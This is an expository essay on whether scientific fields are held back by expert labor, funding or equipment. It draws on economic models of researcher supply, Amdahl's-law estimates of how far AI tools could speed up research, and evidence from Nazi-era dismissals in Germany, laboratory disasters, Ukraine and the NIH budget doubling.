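# Which Research Fields Are Limited by Expert Labor Rather Than Funding or Experiments

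## What it means for a field to be short of experts

Scientific research depends on expert labor, which is the working time of people trained to do research in a field, from choosing problems to judging results. It also requires equipment, materials, computing power, time for experiments to run, and validation, which is the work of establishing that a result is correct and what it supports. Funding differs from these inputs because it pays for most of them. Since salaries are usually the largest item in a research budget, a laboratory that is short of people can also be described as short of money.

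Fields use the inputs in very different proportions. A number theorist can get a long way with time and good colleagues, while a particle physicist may wait years for an accelerator. Economists call the input that holds production back the binding constraint. In a research field, it is the input whose increase would raise output most if the others stayed the same. Because the inputs are measured in different units, they are easiest to compare in percentages, for example by asking whether ten percent more researcher hours would do more for the field than ten percent more microscope time. The binding constraint can change, since a field that doubled its researchers without adding microscopes would soon be limited by microscope time.

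Worries about a shortage of researchers were common enough in the United States in the 1950s that *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958) examined for the RAND Corporation whether a shortage existed and in what sense one could exist. AI has made the question more pressing. If software can do part of a researcher's work for far less than a researcher's salary, it should speed up fields limited by expert hours a good deal and other fields very little.

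### Three meanings of a labor shortage

A complaint that a field is short of experts can refer to any of three situations, which call for different remedies.

The field may simply spend most of its money on people, which doesn't show that they are hard to hire. Economists call the fraction of spending that goes to one input its cost share, and labor's cost share in research is high. American universities spent more than $117 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024, according to *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), a brief from NCSES, the federal agency for science statistics. Salaries and benefits took $51.5 billion, or 44%, according to the agency's breakdown by type of cost, *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Equipment expensive enough for universities to record as a capital asset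 took $3.6 billion, about 3%. The labor figure is, if anything, low, because it leaves out salaries that partner organizations paid from the $10.5 billion they received. For research and development as a whole, including industry, Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts the labor share at around two-thirds.

A different complaint is that money cannot buy more good people. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explains that spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay, so if the number cannot grow, every extra dollar goes to higher pay. One firm with a new grant can still hire researchers away from other firms, but all firms cannot do so at once. The effect of more money therefore depends on the labor supply response, which is how far it brings in more researchers rather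 than raising the pay of existing ones. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this response to be weak in the United States. Between 1980 and 1984, during a defense build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a fraction of GDP. By Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, that raised the pay of physicists by 6.2% and of aeronautical engineers by 5%.

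These are short-run effects, and they arise partly because a doctorate takes four to eight years. Prospective students also know little about salaries, which makes it hard for them to respond when pay rises. Romer had an assistant begin applications to sixty leading graduate departments in science and engineering, and none supplied the distribution of its graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools included salary information in the application packet.

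Finally, a field may have more trained people than paid posts. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in the natural sciences and engineering until the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995. Most of the growth came from foreign students, whose number doubled. Over the same years, job prospects for new doctorates generally worsened, and what Romer calls dead-end postdoctoral positions became common in some fields, though demand in computer science stayed strong. Supply did eventually respond, and in some fields it exceeded demand. Such a field is short of money to employ the people it already has. It may still lack research judgment, by which I mean skill at choosing problems, scoping projects and telling which results to trust. That skill comes with years of practice, and a new doctorate does not guarantee it.

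Public argument tends to switch between these meanings. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) lists five meanings of a shortage of science doctorates. Four compare the number produced with a benchmark: past output, the output of rival countries, what the producers would like, or what the nation supposedly needs. The other is a failure to meet market demand, and it is the only one that sets off its own correction, because employers raise their offers and more young people enter the field. Butz and colleagues also warn that adding workers will destabilize the market unless there are also more jobs at least ten years out.

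### Why a movable budget hides the shortage

Suppose a laboratory director finds that another $100,000 would yield more if spent on a postdoctoral researcher than on instruments. The director moves money from instruments to salaries. Each additional hire adds a little less than the one before, and each instrument given up is a slightly greater loss, so the director stops moving money when the last dollar yields the same in either use. Jones formally models this behavior as a laboratory dividing a fixed budget between people and machines, at given prices, to make the fastest progress. Once it has, no input is scarcer than any other per dollar, and a little more money would help about as much whichever input it was spent on.

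A true labor shortage therefore has to come from something that stops the shifting, and the main candidate is that the supply of expert labor across the whole field responds only weakly to spending. Individual laboratories may not recognize the shortage, because each can hire at the going rate by outbidding a neighbor, and its director sees only that researchers are expensive. Only a funder who looks at the whole field can see that another $10 million has bought hardly any additional hours of work. Instruments can be in short supply for the same reason, since no amount of money will deliver a second large telescope by next year. Grant rules that forbid moving money between budget lines produce a milder form of shortage.

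Romer estimates that raising American research spending by one percent of GDP would have taken about $100 billion a year around 2000. At $200,000 to hire and equip each worker, that would require half a million additional people, who would have to be trained or recruited from elsewhere.

Cheap machine labor also helps fields that are not short of experts in this strict sense, when their funds mostly pay salaries. Consider a group that has a grant of $500,000 a year and spends $400,000 of it on four researchers, in a field where dozens of qualified people are looking for posts. The field is short of funds. Software that did the work of two of the researchers for a few thousand dollars would free nearly $200,000, which the group could spend on materials, more software or somebody who would otherwise have left research. A larger grant would have achieved the same thing in this field. In a field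 where more money brings in few additional experts, however, machine labor can provide hours that no grant could have bought.

### The production function and Amdahl's law

How much a field gains depends on how well its other inputs can keep up. Economists often describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

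Y is research output, L is expert labor, whether human or machine, and K is everything else, such as instruments, materials and computing power. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labor matters relative to K. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. The exponent ρ is calculated from σ. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is Y = L^α × K^(1−α).

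Let both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1, and then multiply labor by ten while everything else stays put. In practice AI tools might do this by letting each researcher get ten times as much done, a researcher uplift of ten. The research speedup, the factor by which the whole field advances faster after every other limit has had its effect, comes out smaller:

| Weight of labor, α | Output, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 |
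|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 7.9 |

The ceiling is what unlimited labor would achieve. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labor produces most of the gain that unlimited labor would. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, although returns still diminish.

When σ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/[α/L + (1−α)/K]. This describes a project with two sequential steps, in which the researchers' part takes a fraction α of a year and experiments take the remaining 1−α. Ten times the labor shortens the first step to α/10 but leaves the experiments as long as before. Y is the number of projects finished per year, which is one divided by the total time. Under Amdahl's law in computer science, if a fraction f of a sequential process goes S times faster, the whole goes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times faster. The two formulas match when K = 1, f = α and S = L.

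Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to whole fields. Thought and routine labor make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in mathematics, so the maximum speedup is tenfold. In commercial aviation, where prototypes, physical tests and certification take most of the effort, AI might address 30%, which caps the speedup at about 1.4 times. Duraisamy offers these percentages as guesses, but they show how much the maximum speedup depends on the share of the work AI can address.

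At the starting point, one percent more labor raises output by α percent, and a laboratory that has equalized its returns per dollar across inputs spends the fraction α of its budget on labor. Labor's share of the budget is therefore an estimate of the weight α, provided the director was free to move money between inputs.

Being able to move money between inputs also raises the ceilings on speedup. When labor becomes ten times as productive per dollar, a sensible director cuts the labor budget and spends the savings on whatever now limits the work. Applied to labor, Jones's formula then gives speedups of 2.3 and 6.8 at σ = 0.5, instead of 1.8 and 5.3, and the ceilings rise from 2 and 10 to 4 and 100. These higher figures hold only if the money can buy more of the other input. Where it can't, because the telescope is fully booked or a clinical trial can't be shortened, the figures in the table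 are a better guide.

A value of 0.5 for σ has some empirical support. Jones reports an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated the corresponding parameter for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median equivalent to a σ of about 0.5. However, that study used differences among the people on a team, so it measures how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, and applying the result to people and machines is an assumption. Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for a single regression on a large dataset would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, so something else must have limited its progress.

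In the same model, the share of research work that machines can do matters more than how well they do it. If labor is two-thirds of spending and σ is 0.5, machines that were infinitely good at a quarter of what human researchers now do would speed up progress by at most a factor of 4. If they were infinitely good at 90% of that work, the limit would be a factor of 225.

### Uneven gains across stages and fields

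"Labor" in these formulas covers everything that researchers do. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide it into four stages: generating a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They measure scientific productivity by multiplying four numbers, one for each stage. In their example, a team wants a small-molecule drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The question arises because no such molecule is known. The idea specifies a class of molecules and what would count as success. Design produces particular candidates, and its productivity is the chance that a candidate works when tested. Testing productivity is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. An AI model that raised the chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would cut the expected number of tests from 1,000 to 100.

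Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most at the design stage so far, and they explain this with criteria from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A problem suits AI when there are too many possibilities to search exhaustively, the objective is clear, and researchers have plenty of data or can simulate it. Protein structure met all three conditions, and DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts it well. Questions at the edge of theoretical physics meet few of them. Fields differ just as much in testing. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and computer chips, which need physical tests, with software, where an AI system can run through all four stages thousands of times without laboratory work. These uneven gains amount to differential acceleration, in which some lines of research speed up relative to others.

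If output is the product of the four numbers, doubling any one of them doubles output, however low the others are, so a tool that improves only one can keep raising output without reaching a ceiling. Another model that Agrawal and colleagues describe comes closer to the idea of a bottleneck. In it, output depends on how evenly researchers are spread across many tasks, and it falls sharply when almost nobody performs one of them. A new tool can then create a shortage as well as relieve one. In materials science, they argue, AI concentrates researchers in design and leaves few working on physical synthesis. They also cite work by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to check and interpret its predictions.

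The chapter's argument depends on human judgment staying indispensable at some stages for about ten years. Agrawal and colleagues call this an assumption, and their own footnotes give reasons to treat it as tentative. They use the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from two or three examples, as a prime example of reasoning that is hard for AI. In early 2024, leading models struggled to score above 9% on them. By the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5%. On a harder successor test, the best systems' scores rose from low single digits to 54% by January 2026.

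### The evidence, and how it misleads

Cost shares are the easiest evidence to find, but they describe the effects of small changes to the present mix of inputs, not a tenfold change in labor. They also leave out waiting time, and Amdahl's law depends on shares of time. A cell culture that needs three weeks to grow costs almost nothing while it grows, so an experiment can take up most of the calendar and very little of the budget. Cost shares can also omit equipment that another institution owns. A university's accounts, for example, leave out the accelerator that a government laboratory owns. And if experts are scarce and hard to replace, their pay and cost share rise, so a high share may reflect the price of labor more than the amount the work requires.

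Pay and vacancies look like more direct signs of scarcity. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, defined a shortage as unfilled vacancies at the pay employers currently offer, and showed how one can persist even while pay rises. Pay takes time to adjust, and if demand keeps growing, the pay needed to fill every post can rise just as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that employers add 1,000 posts a year, each $1,000 rise in annual pay removes 200 vacancies, and pay rises by $1,000 a year for every 400 vacancies. The market then settles at 2,000 vacancies, with pay rising by $5,000 every year, for as long as demand keeps growing at that rate. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, applied this account to American engineers and scientists. Long-standing vacancies can therefore arise without any failure in the training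 system. They can also arise because an employer is short of money and will not pay the going rate.

High pay is also an ambiguous sign of a shortage. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American innovation from 1929 to 2020, argues that established firms recruit researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential competitors, a tactic that works best where higher wages attract few new researchers. Pay in such a market overstates what another researcher would add to knowledge. At universities, pay can understate a shortage, because fixed salary scales may keep it flat even when no good candidates are available.

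Long queues for equipment suggest that instruments limit a field, but they are imperfect evidence because much scientific equipment is free to researchers who win time on it, and people ask for more of a free thing than they would buy. A field with long queues can also be short of experts, if the data then sit for years because no one is available to analyze them.

Researchers' own reports are useful because researchers know how they spend their time, but they know less about the field as a whole. A professor who wants a bigger grant to hire two postdocs could report a shortage of money or of labor, depending on how the survey question is worded. Most people also notice a shortage of their own time more than a limit they have worked around for twenty years.

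The most persuasive evidence comes from sudden losses, when a war, a purge or a funding cut removes one input and leaves the others largely intact. If output falls much further after a department loses its scientists than after it loses its buildings, the difference is hard to explain by prices or wording. But the effect of losing scientists is an imperfect guide to the effect of adding them. A department that loses its best people also loses their students and a reason for others to join, and the damage from losing an eminent physicist does not measure the benefit of adding an average one. These events also usually remove more than one input, and the losses are usually not random.

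## German universities, 1933 to 1980, and the loss of scientists compared with the loss of laboratories

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically unwelcome people from the German civil service, which included university staff. At Göttingen alone, Emmy Noether, Richard Courant and Max Born lost their posts. The dismissals went on until 1940 and reached Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938. Between 1942 and 1945, Allied bombing wrecked many of the buildings where the remaining scientists worked. Because the same universities lost people and facilities in separate episodes, Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, could compare how each loss affected research in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

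### The design of the study

Waldinger observed the departments in 1926 and 1931, before the dismissals; in 1940, between the dismissals and the bombing; and in 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980, after both. For each department, he determined what percentage of its scientists the government had dismissed and what percentage of its facilities the bombs had destroyed, and he measured output by the scientists' publications.

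The percentages of scientists and laboratories lost varied widely between departments, for reasons that had little to do with their scientific prospects. Some departments had employed many Jewish scientists and others none. Bombers targeted cities and industry, so a chemistry institute's survival depended mostly on its location. These episodes therefore help separate the effects of people and equipment, which is hard to do in ordinary times because good departments attract both good people and good equipment.

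The regression takes each department's output at each date, subtracts the department's usual output and the general rise or fall at that date, and relates the remainder to the two percentages. It estimates a separate effect for each later date, which can show whether a loss was temporary or lasting. The results are in standard deviations, which measure the typical spread between departments. If departments follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations moves a department from the middle to about the 42nd percentile, and a drop of 0.05 moves it to about the 48th.

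### Lasting and passing losses

A department that lost 10% of its scientists had output 0.2 standard deviations lower, and the gap was still there in 1980. Losing the same share of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, an effect that had faded by 1961. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that by 1970 the bombed universities were doing slightly better than the others, and think this was because they benefited from upgrading during reconstruction.

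Over the whole period to 1980, the dismissals reduced the affected departments' publications by about 33.5% and the bombing by about 5.7%. These totals depend on the size and duration of each loss as well as on how much a scientist or a laboratory contributed, so the effects per 10% lost are the better comparison.

The dismissed scientists' own missing work cannot explain why the loss of output persisted until 1980, because a physicist dismissed at 40 in 1933 would have been 87 by then. Waldinger's explanation is recruitment. Departments that had lost scientists went on to hire less successful ones, and losing a top scientist did far more damage than losing an average one, because top scientists attract other good scientists. Training suffered as well. Ganguli and Waldinger cite earlier work in which doctoral students had worse careers if their department had lost high-quality mathematicians.

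A department that lost its best physicist in 1933 could fill the post the next year and have as many hours of expert labor as before, but it could not so easily replace that physicist's research judgment or reputation, which affected every later appointment. The lasting damage was therefore not mainly a shortage of working hours.

### What the comparison can bear

The short-run gap between 0.2 and 0.05 is less certain because the first observation after the bombing dates from 1950, five years after the last raid. By then, universities had had time to repair roofs, borrow rooms and buy glassware. Output between 1945 and 1949 is missing from the data. Departments could also share buildings, so a physics institute that lost its rooms might keep working in another department's. In that case, the 0.05 measures only the harm that remained after sharing.

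Records of how much of a building was destroyed are also rough, and random errors in them pull the estimated effect of losing facilities towards zero. When Waldinger corrects for these errors, the effect of losing 10% of facilities rises to 0.13. The effect of losing scientists is still larger, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 4.

If facilities stand for everything except labor in the previous section's production function, a ratio of 4 implies that α, the weight of labor, is 0.8, and a ratio of 1.5 implies about 0.6. Jones's figure for labor's share of research spending, two-thirds, is between these two values. The German evidence is therefore consistent with a fairly ordinary research budget, in which people matter more than buildings because the university spends more on them.

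The bombing figure also averages over subjects with very different needs. A mathematician who loses an office can work at home if the library survives, while a chemist without a laboratory can do little except write up old results. For illustration, if bombing did no harm to mathematics and the three subjects count equally, an average effect of 0.05 would mean 0.075 in physics and chemistry. The corrected average of 0.13 would mean nearly 0.2 in those two subjects, about the same as the average effect of losing scientists.

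The persistence is the more striking result and the harder one to dismiss, and it is evidence of how easily each input could be replaced. After the war, governments could pay builders and instrument makers for new laboratories, but money did not bring back the people who had left. In the terms of the previous section, spending increased the supply of facilities but hardly affected the supply of leading scientists.

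Even so, these lasting losses were in individual departments, and they may overstate the loss to a field as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad, so Britain and the United States gained much of what Göttingen lost. Something similar may have happened within Germany. A talented chemist who would otherwise have joined a depleted department presumably took a post at an intact one, lowering output at the first and raising it at the second. Because the regression compares the two, it would count that move twice, although chemistry as a whole had lost nothing. (The emigration of Soviet mathematicians to America raises the same problem from the receiving side.) Some of the departments that lost most had also been exceptionally strong in 1931. Few departments stay exceptional for fifty years under any government, so the losses would look more permanent than they were.

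Most physics and chemistry in the 1930s used equipment that was cheap by later standards, and large shared instruments were rare, so an institute bombed in 1944 had less valuable equipment to lose than a modern one would.

### Fires, floods and fourteen years of mice

In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied modern equipment losses and found lasting damage. They searched news archives and incident reports for accidents, natural disasters and crimes that destroyed research laboratories between 1980 and 2012, mostly in North America and Western Europe. They excluded events that injured scientists or resulted from a scientist's own carelessness. To fill in details of the losses, they wrote to about 16,000 scientists and received 1,475 answers. This gave them 102 events and 244 affected laboratory heads. They matched each laboratory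 head to an unaffected scientist at another institution with a similar field, career stage and publication record.

Before the events, the two groups published at the same rate, just under four papers a year. Afterwards, the affected group published about 16% less, or 0.62 fewer papers a year, and the gap showed no sign of closing 20 years later. Papers in the top 5% for quality declined about twice as much as those in the bottom half. Laboratory heads in the same departments whose laboratories were undamaged published as much as before, as did those with losses below $100,000, so general disruption is an unlikely cause.

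The effect depended mostly on the kind of equipment lost. About 40% of the laboratories lost only generic equipment, meaning rooms, infrastructure and anything a supplier sells. Their heads published less for two years at most. The lasting decline came from laboratories that also lost specialized equipment and materials, which the scientists had made themselves for a particular line of research. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did an estimated $4 million of damage to two cancer-related laboratories. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

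Baruffaldi and Gaessler describe the difference with a small model. Let G be a scientist's generic equipment, E the specialized equipment, and i the fraction of working time that goes into building E. Then

dE/dt = i × G

R = (1 − i) × A × E^β

The first line gives the rate at which specialized equipment accumulates. In the second, R is research output, A is how productive the current topic is, and β is how much specialized equipment matters. The best plan is to build first and produce results later. If a fire destroys E, the scientist has to go back to building, with older generic equipment and fewer working years left, and so never quite catches up. A scientist whose topic was nearly exhausted is an exception, because the old equipment was a reason to stay with that topic and losing it makes a better one worth starting. Consistent with this, heads of older laboratories tended to change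 direction after a loss and recover. Some heads of very old laboratories who had lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive than before. But the age of a laboratory is only a proxy for the age of its equipment, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that senior scientists may recover for other reasons, such as better access to money or collaborators.

In this model, specialized equipment is largely the product of past expert labor, because scientists can get it only by spending time making it. The strains at Santa Cruz would appear in a budget as materials, but replacing them would have taken years of skilled work, as well as years of breeding that extra staff could not have shortened much. Part of the apparent dependence on equipment is therefore a dependence on earlier work.

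The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Waldinger followed departments, which can recover by renovating or hiring, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individual scientists, who remain affected by the loss. Generic equipment proved replaceable in both studies. But the laboratory disasters cannot be used to judge whether people or equipment matter more, because Baruffaldi and Gaessler deliberately excluded losses of people. Their 16% is also not comparable with the effect of losing a tenth of a department's facilities. A typical laboratory owns equipment and materials worth between $250,000 and $1 million, and most of the losses were between $100,000 and $1 million, so many of these scientists lost a large share of their equipment and materials.

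### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine lost both scientists and laboratories when Russia invaded in February 2022. Early evidence that Ganguli and Waldinger collected up to the spring of 2023 shows that the number of papers by scientists in Ukraine fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2022. At the country's top 100 universities, it fell from 8,709 to 7,857.

Ganguli and Waldinger searched news reports in English and Ukrainian to see whether physical damage explained the decline in output, and found that 22 of the 100 universities had been damaged. Output fell no further at those 22 than at the rest. They infer that the loss of people was the main cause.

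Nobody knows how many researchers have left Ukraine. Ganguli and Waldinger followed 535 of the most prolific scientists and found that 5.4% had published with a foreign affiliation since the war began. That misses emigrants who had not yet published abroad or still gave only their Ukrainian address. The education ministry estimated that 6,000 of 60,000 researchers (10%) had left. A survey by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, cited by Ganguli and Waldinger, put the figure at 18.9%, though its respondents may not be typical. None of these figures covers scientists who stayed in the country but joined the army or fled to another region.

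The Ukrainian evidence on whether losing people or equipment does more harm is much weaker than the German evidence. Ganguli and Waldinger reach their conclusion by elimination, without showing that the universities that lost more scientists published less. They also warn that papers take a long time to appear, and this delay probably favors their conclusion. A scientist whose laboratory burned down in March 2022 could still publish experiments from 2021, but one who was fighting or looking for somewhere to live might not finish the manuscript. The comparison also leaves out damage that affected every university. By January 2023 the war had reportedly damaged 40% of the energy system, and power cuts stop experiments even in intact buildings. Direct damage to research buildings was still modest. The National Academy of Sciences estimated it at about $13 million in October 2022, so the absence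 of a visible effect is little evidence of what heavier destruction would do.

Money also played a part in the loss of people. The war in Ukraine led to budget cuts and then layoffs, and scientists who are laid off often leave research for good. Research salaries had also collapsed with the Soviet Union. George Soros then funded small grants for nearly 30,000 scientists, and Ganguli's earlier research found that the grants induced scientists to stay in research. In Ukraine, the Simons Foundation has funded grants that include salaries for 405 specialists and doctoral candidates. Such grants are cheap because the recipients are already trained. A larger grant may not bring scientists back after they have left research.

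## American biomedical research and what happened when its funding changed

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for rising research costs, the increase was 66%, according to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009). The budget then almost stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its real value by about 11%.

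When funding surges and then stops growing, the effects help show whether a field is short of money or people. If it is short of people, extra money should mostly raise pay, and most qualified researchers should still find support when funding slows. If it is short of money, extra funding should bring in more researchers, and a slowdown should leave good ones without grants.

### Larger grants and more postdocs

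The NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a scientist to run a laboratory where postdocs and graduate students do most of the hands-on work. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new R01 grants rose by 30%, from 3,476 to 4,526. The average grant grew from about $217,000 to $345,000, a similar percentage increase after adjusting for inflation.

Laboratory heads used much of the money to hire. The number of postdocs in biomedical laboratories rose rapidly while the number of laboratory heads barely changed. The difference was smaller across the life sciences, where the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% and the number of senior faculty by 13%. Many of the additional postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had trained outside the United States. The extra money brought in people faster than American graduate schools could have trained them.

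The number of scientists applying for grants also rose. The table adds Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time applicants to those for scientists whom the NIH had funded before. It counts people rather than proposals because one person may submit several.

| Fiscal year | Applicants | Applicants funded | Share funded | Share of first-time applicants funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 17,139 | 5,905 | 34% | 24% |
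| 2003 | 20,027 | 6,923 | 35% | 23% |
| 2006 | 22,946 | 5,704 | 25% | 17% |

During the doubling, applicants and grant holders both increased by about 17%, so the chance of success hardly changed. Over the next three years, the number of applicants rose by another 15% while the number funded fell by 18%. This suggests a shortage of money, provided that the unfunded applicants had good projects. The best evidence on the quality of unfunded projects comes from the National Science Foundation, which supports mostly non-medical research. In 1997, it funded 76% of the proposals its reviewers rated highly. In 2006, it funded 62%, and the highly rated proposals it declined had asked for $2 billion.

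A shortage of money also uses up expert labor. The NIH received about four proposals for each new R01 grant in 2003 and about six in 2006, partly because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more than once. Writing the extra proposals took time away from research or from reviewing other people's proposals.

### Why a surge leaves recruits stranded

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble after 2003 with a formula that economists normally apply to investment in machinery:

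K_t = I_t + (1 − δ) × K_(t−1)

Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists and 5% leave each year. It needs 500 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow to 13,000 in five years, a net gain of 600 a year, it has to recruit 1,100 people in the first year and 1,220 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 650 a year. Openings fall by nearly half without any budget cut, just as the largest groups of trainees start looking for jobs.

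In the United States, the real budget also fell, and young scientists suffered most. About three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs in the 1970s. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of postdocs in the 2000s, when there were more of them, to find academic research posts.

Those who did succeed waited longer for independence. The average age at a first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, and the share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. This trend began well before the doubling, but the NIH did not use the extra money to reverse it. Freeman and Van Reenen think this was a mistake because a grant produces an experienced researcher as well as findings, and a younger researcher has more years to use that experience. If people acquire research judgment mainly by choosing their own projects, making them wait until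 their forties to do so also delays their judgment.

### How much of the money goes into pay

When the government spends more on research, some of the money goes into higher pay for scientists and engineers, as Goolsbee found during the defense build-up of the early 1980s. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, he therefore concludes that the usual estimates of the effect of government research spending may be 30 to 50% too high. A program that appears to have bought $100 million worth of extra research may have bought only $67 million to $77 million worth. Private firms that receive no federal money also have to pay the higher salaries, so they do less research.

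Differences in pay between engineering occupations support the argument. The column *rerouting the pork barrel* reports that Goolsbee found defense research spending had a major effect on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Pay did not rise similarly for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay for both groups.

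But recruiting is unusually hard in defense. Defense laboratories and contractors hire only American citizens for critical research, so they can't meet a sudden increase in demand by recruiting abroad, the way biomedical laboratories did during the doubling. The domestic supply of scientists also grows if higher pay lasts long enough for students to notice it and finish a doctorate. Goolsbee's estimate is therefore probably too pessimistic for biomedicine, especially over ten years or more. It may still be roughly right for the first year or two of a surge, or for senior scientists, whom a laboratory can't replace with a newly arrived postdoc. The number of biology postdocs rose only 18% while real spending rose 66%. Some of the difference presumably went into pay, and some into materials, instruments and clinical research.

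How much a pay rise matters depends on the share of costs that goes to labor. The official figure for salaries and benefits at American universities is 44%, but it covers all fields, and the share in biomedicine may be higher or lower. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* examined 5,143 grants that the National Institute of Mental Health, one of the NIH's institutes, first funded between 2012 and 2023. On average, universities charged 47.9% for indirect costs such as buildings and administration. If they add that percentage to all of a project's direct costs, indirect costs take about a third of the total grant. If salaries take 44% of the total, as in universities generally, they are about 65% of the part that the laboratory head controls. A scientist with an ordinary grant would then spend most of the money they control on people, even though biomedicine uses a lot of expensive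 equipment.

### What an additional grant buys

It is hard to show that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles, although their share of the basic research budget had grown. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money, or whether the papers improved.

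Comparisons between individual scientists avoid part of this difficulty. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied people who applied for NIH grants between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so whether an applicant lands just above or just below the funding cutoff is largely luck, and later differences between the two groups should be due to the grant. Winning a grant added only about one publication over the next five years, though the effect was larger for younger scientists.

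The money achieved more than this result suggests, because scientists who narrowly missed a grant kept doing research, many with money from a foundation, their university or another NIH application. In 1997, 45% of new R01 awards went to proposals that the NIH had turned down at least once before. If the runner-up for a $350,000 grant finds $250,000 elsewhere, comparing the winner with the runner-up shows what an extra $100,000 achieves. Dividing that effect by $350,000 makes research look far less productive than it is. Jacob and Lefgren gave unobserved alternative funding as a reason their estimate was too low.

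The cutoff comparison also leaves other NIH funding unchanged. Applicants who narrowly miss a grant still have colleagues, shared equipment and trained assistants, much of this supported by other NIH grants. A cut to the whole budget would reduce that support for everybody. The result also does not apply to applicants well above the cutoff, whose projects the reviewers thought better.

Some evidence suggests that extra funding increases the number of papers without making them better. In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, laboratories with more funding published more, but the average citation impact of their papers was essentially the same. Their most-cited papers did better than those of other laboratories, but this was already true before the extra funding, which suggests that funders had chosen successful laboratories.

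Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, looked beyond the grant holder's own papers to patents by drug and biotechnology companies. They used a quirk in how the NIH ranks proposals. About 180 review panels, each covering a scientific topic, score proposals, and the NIH converts the scores into percentiles within each panel. NIH institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund proposals from many panels in order of rank until their money runs out. An area such as cell signaling in cancer can therefore get more or fewer grants than usual for reasons unrelated to its promise. For example, if ten of the area's proposals are close to the cutoff, one would expect the institute to fund five, so if it funds seven, the area receives a windfall of two grants.

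Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a study of only that disease would have missed them. The estimate counts all company patents in related areas, whether or not they cite NIH-funded work, so it allows for any displacement of private research by public research.

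This rate can't reliably be applied to the whole doubling, where it would give about 3,500 additional patents a year for the extra $13 billion. A windfall in one small area has almost no effect on scientists' pay nationally, whereas doubling the whole budget may raise it considerably. The patent estimate is therefore evidence that additional research was useful, but not of how much additional research a large national increase can buy.

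### The cost of changing topic

Even a field with many unemployed scientists may have too few who work on a particular topic. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a subject and invites proposals on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the study covered NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how closely the wording of an applicant's earlier abstracts matched the aims of each invitation.

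Scientists were far more likely to respond when the subject was close to their existing work. Myers's draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting their work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the usual funding, an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract no longer gives that figure but still describes the switching costs as large. It adds that the benefits of targeted grants may outweigh the extra cost, because the grants attract more productive scientists.

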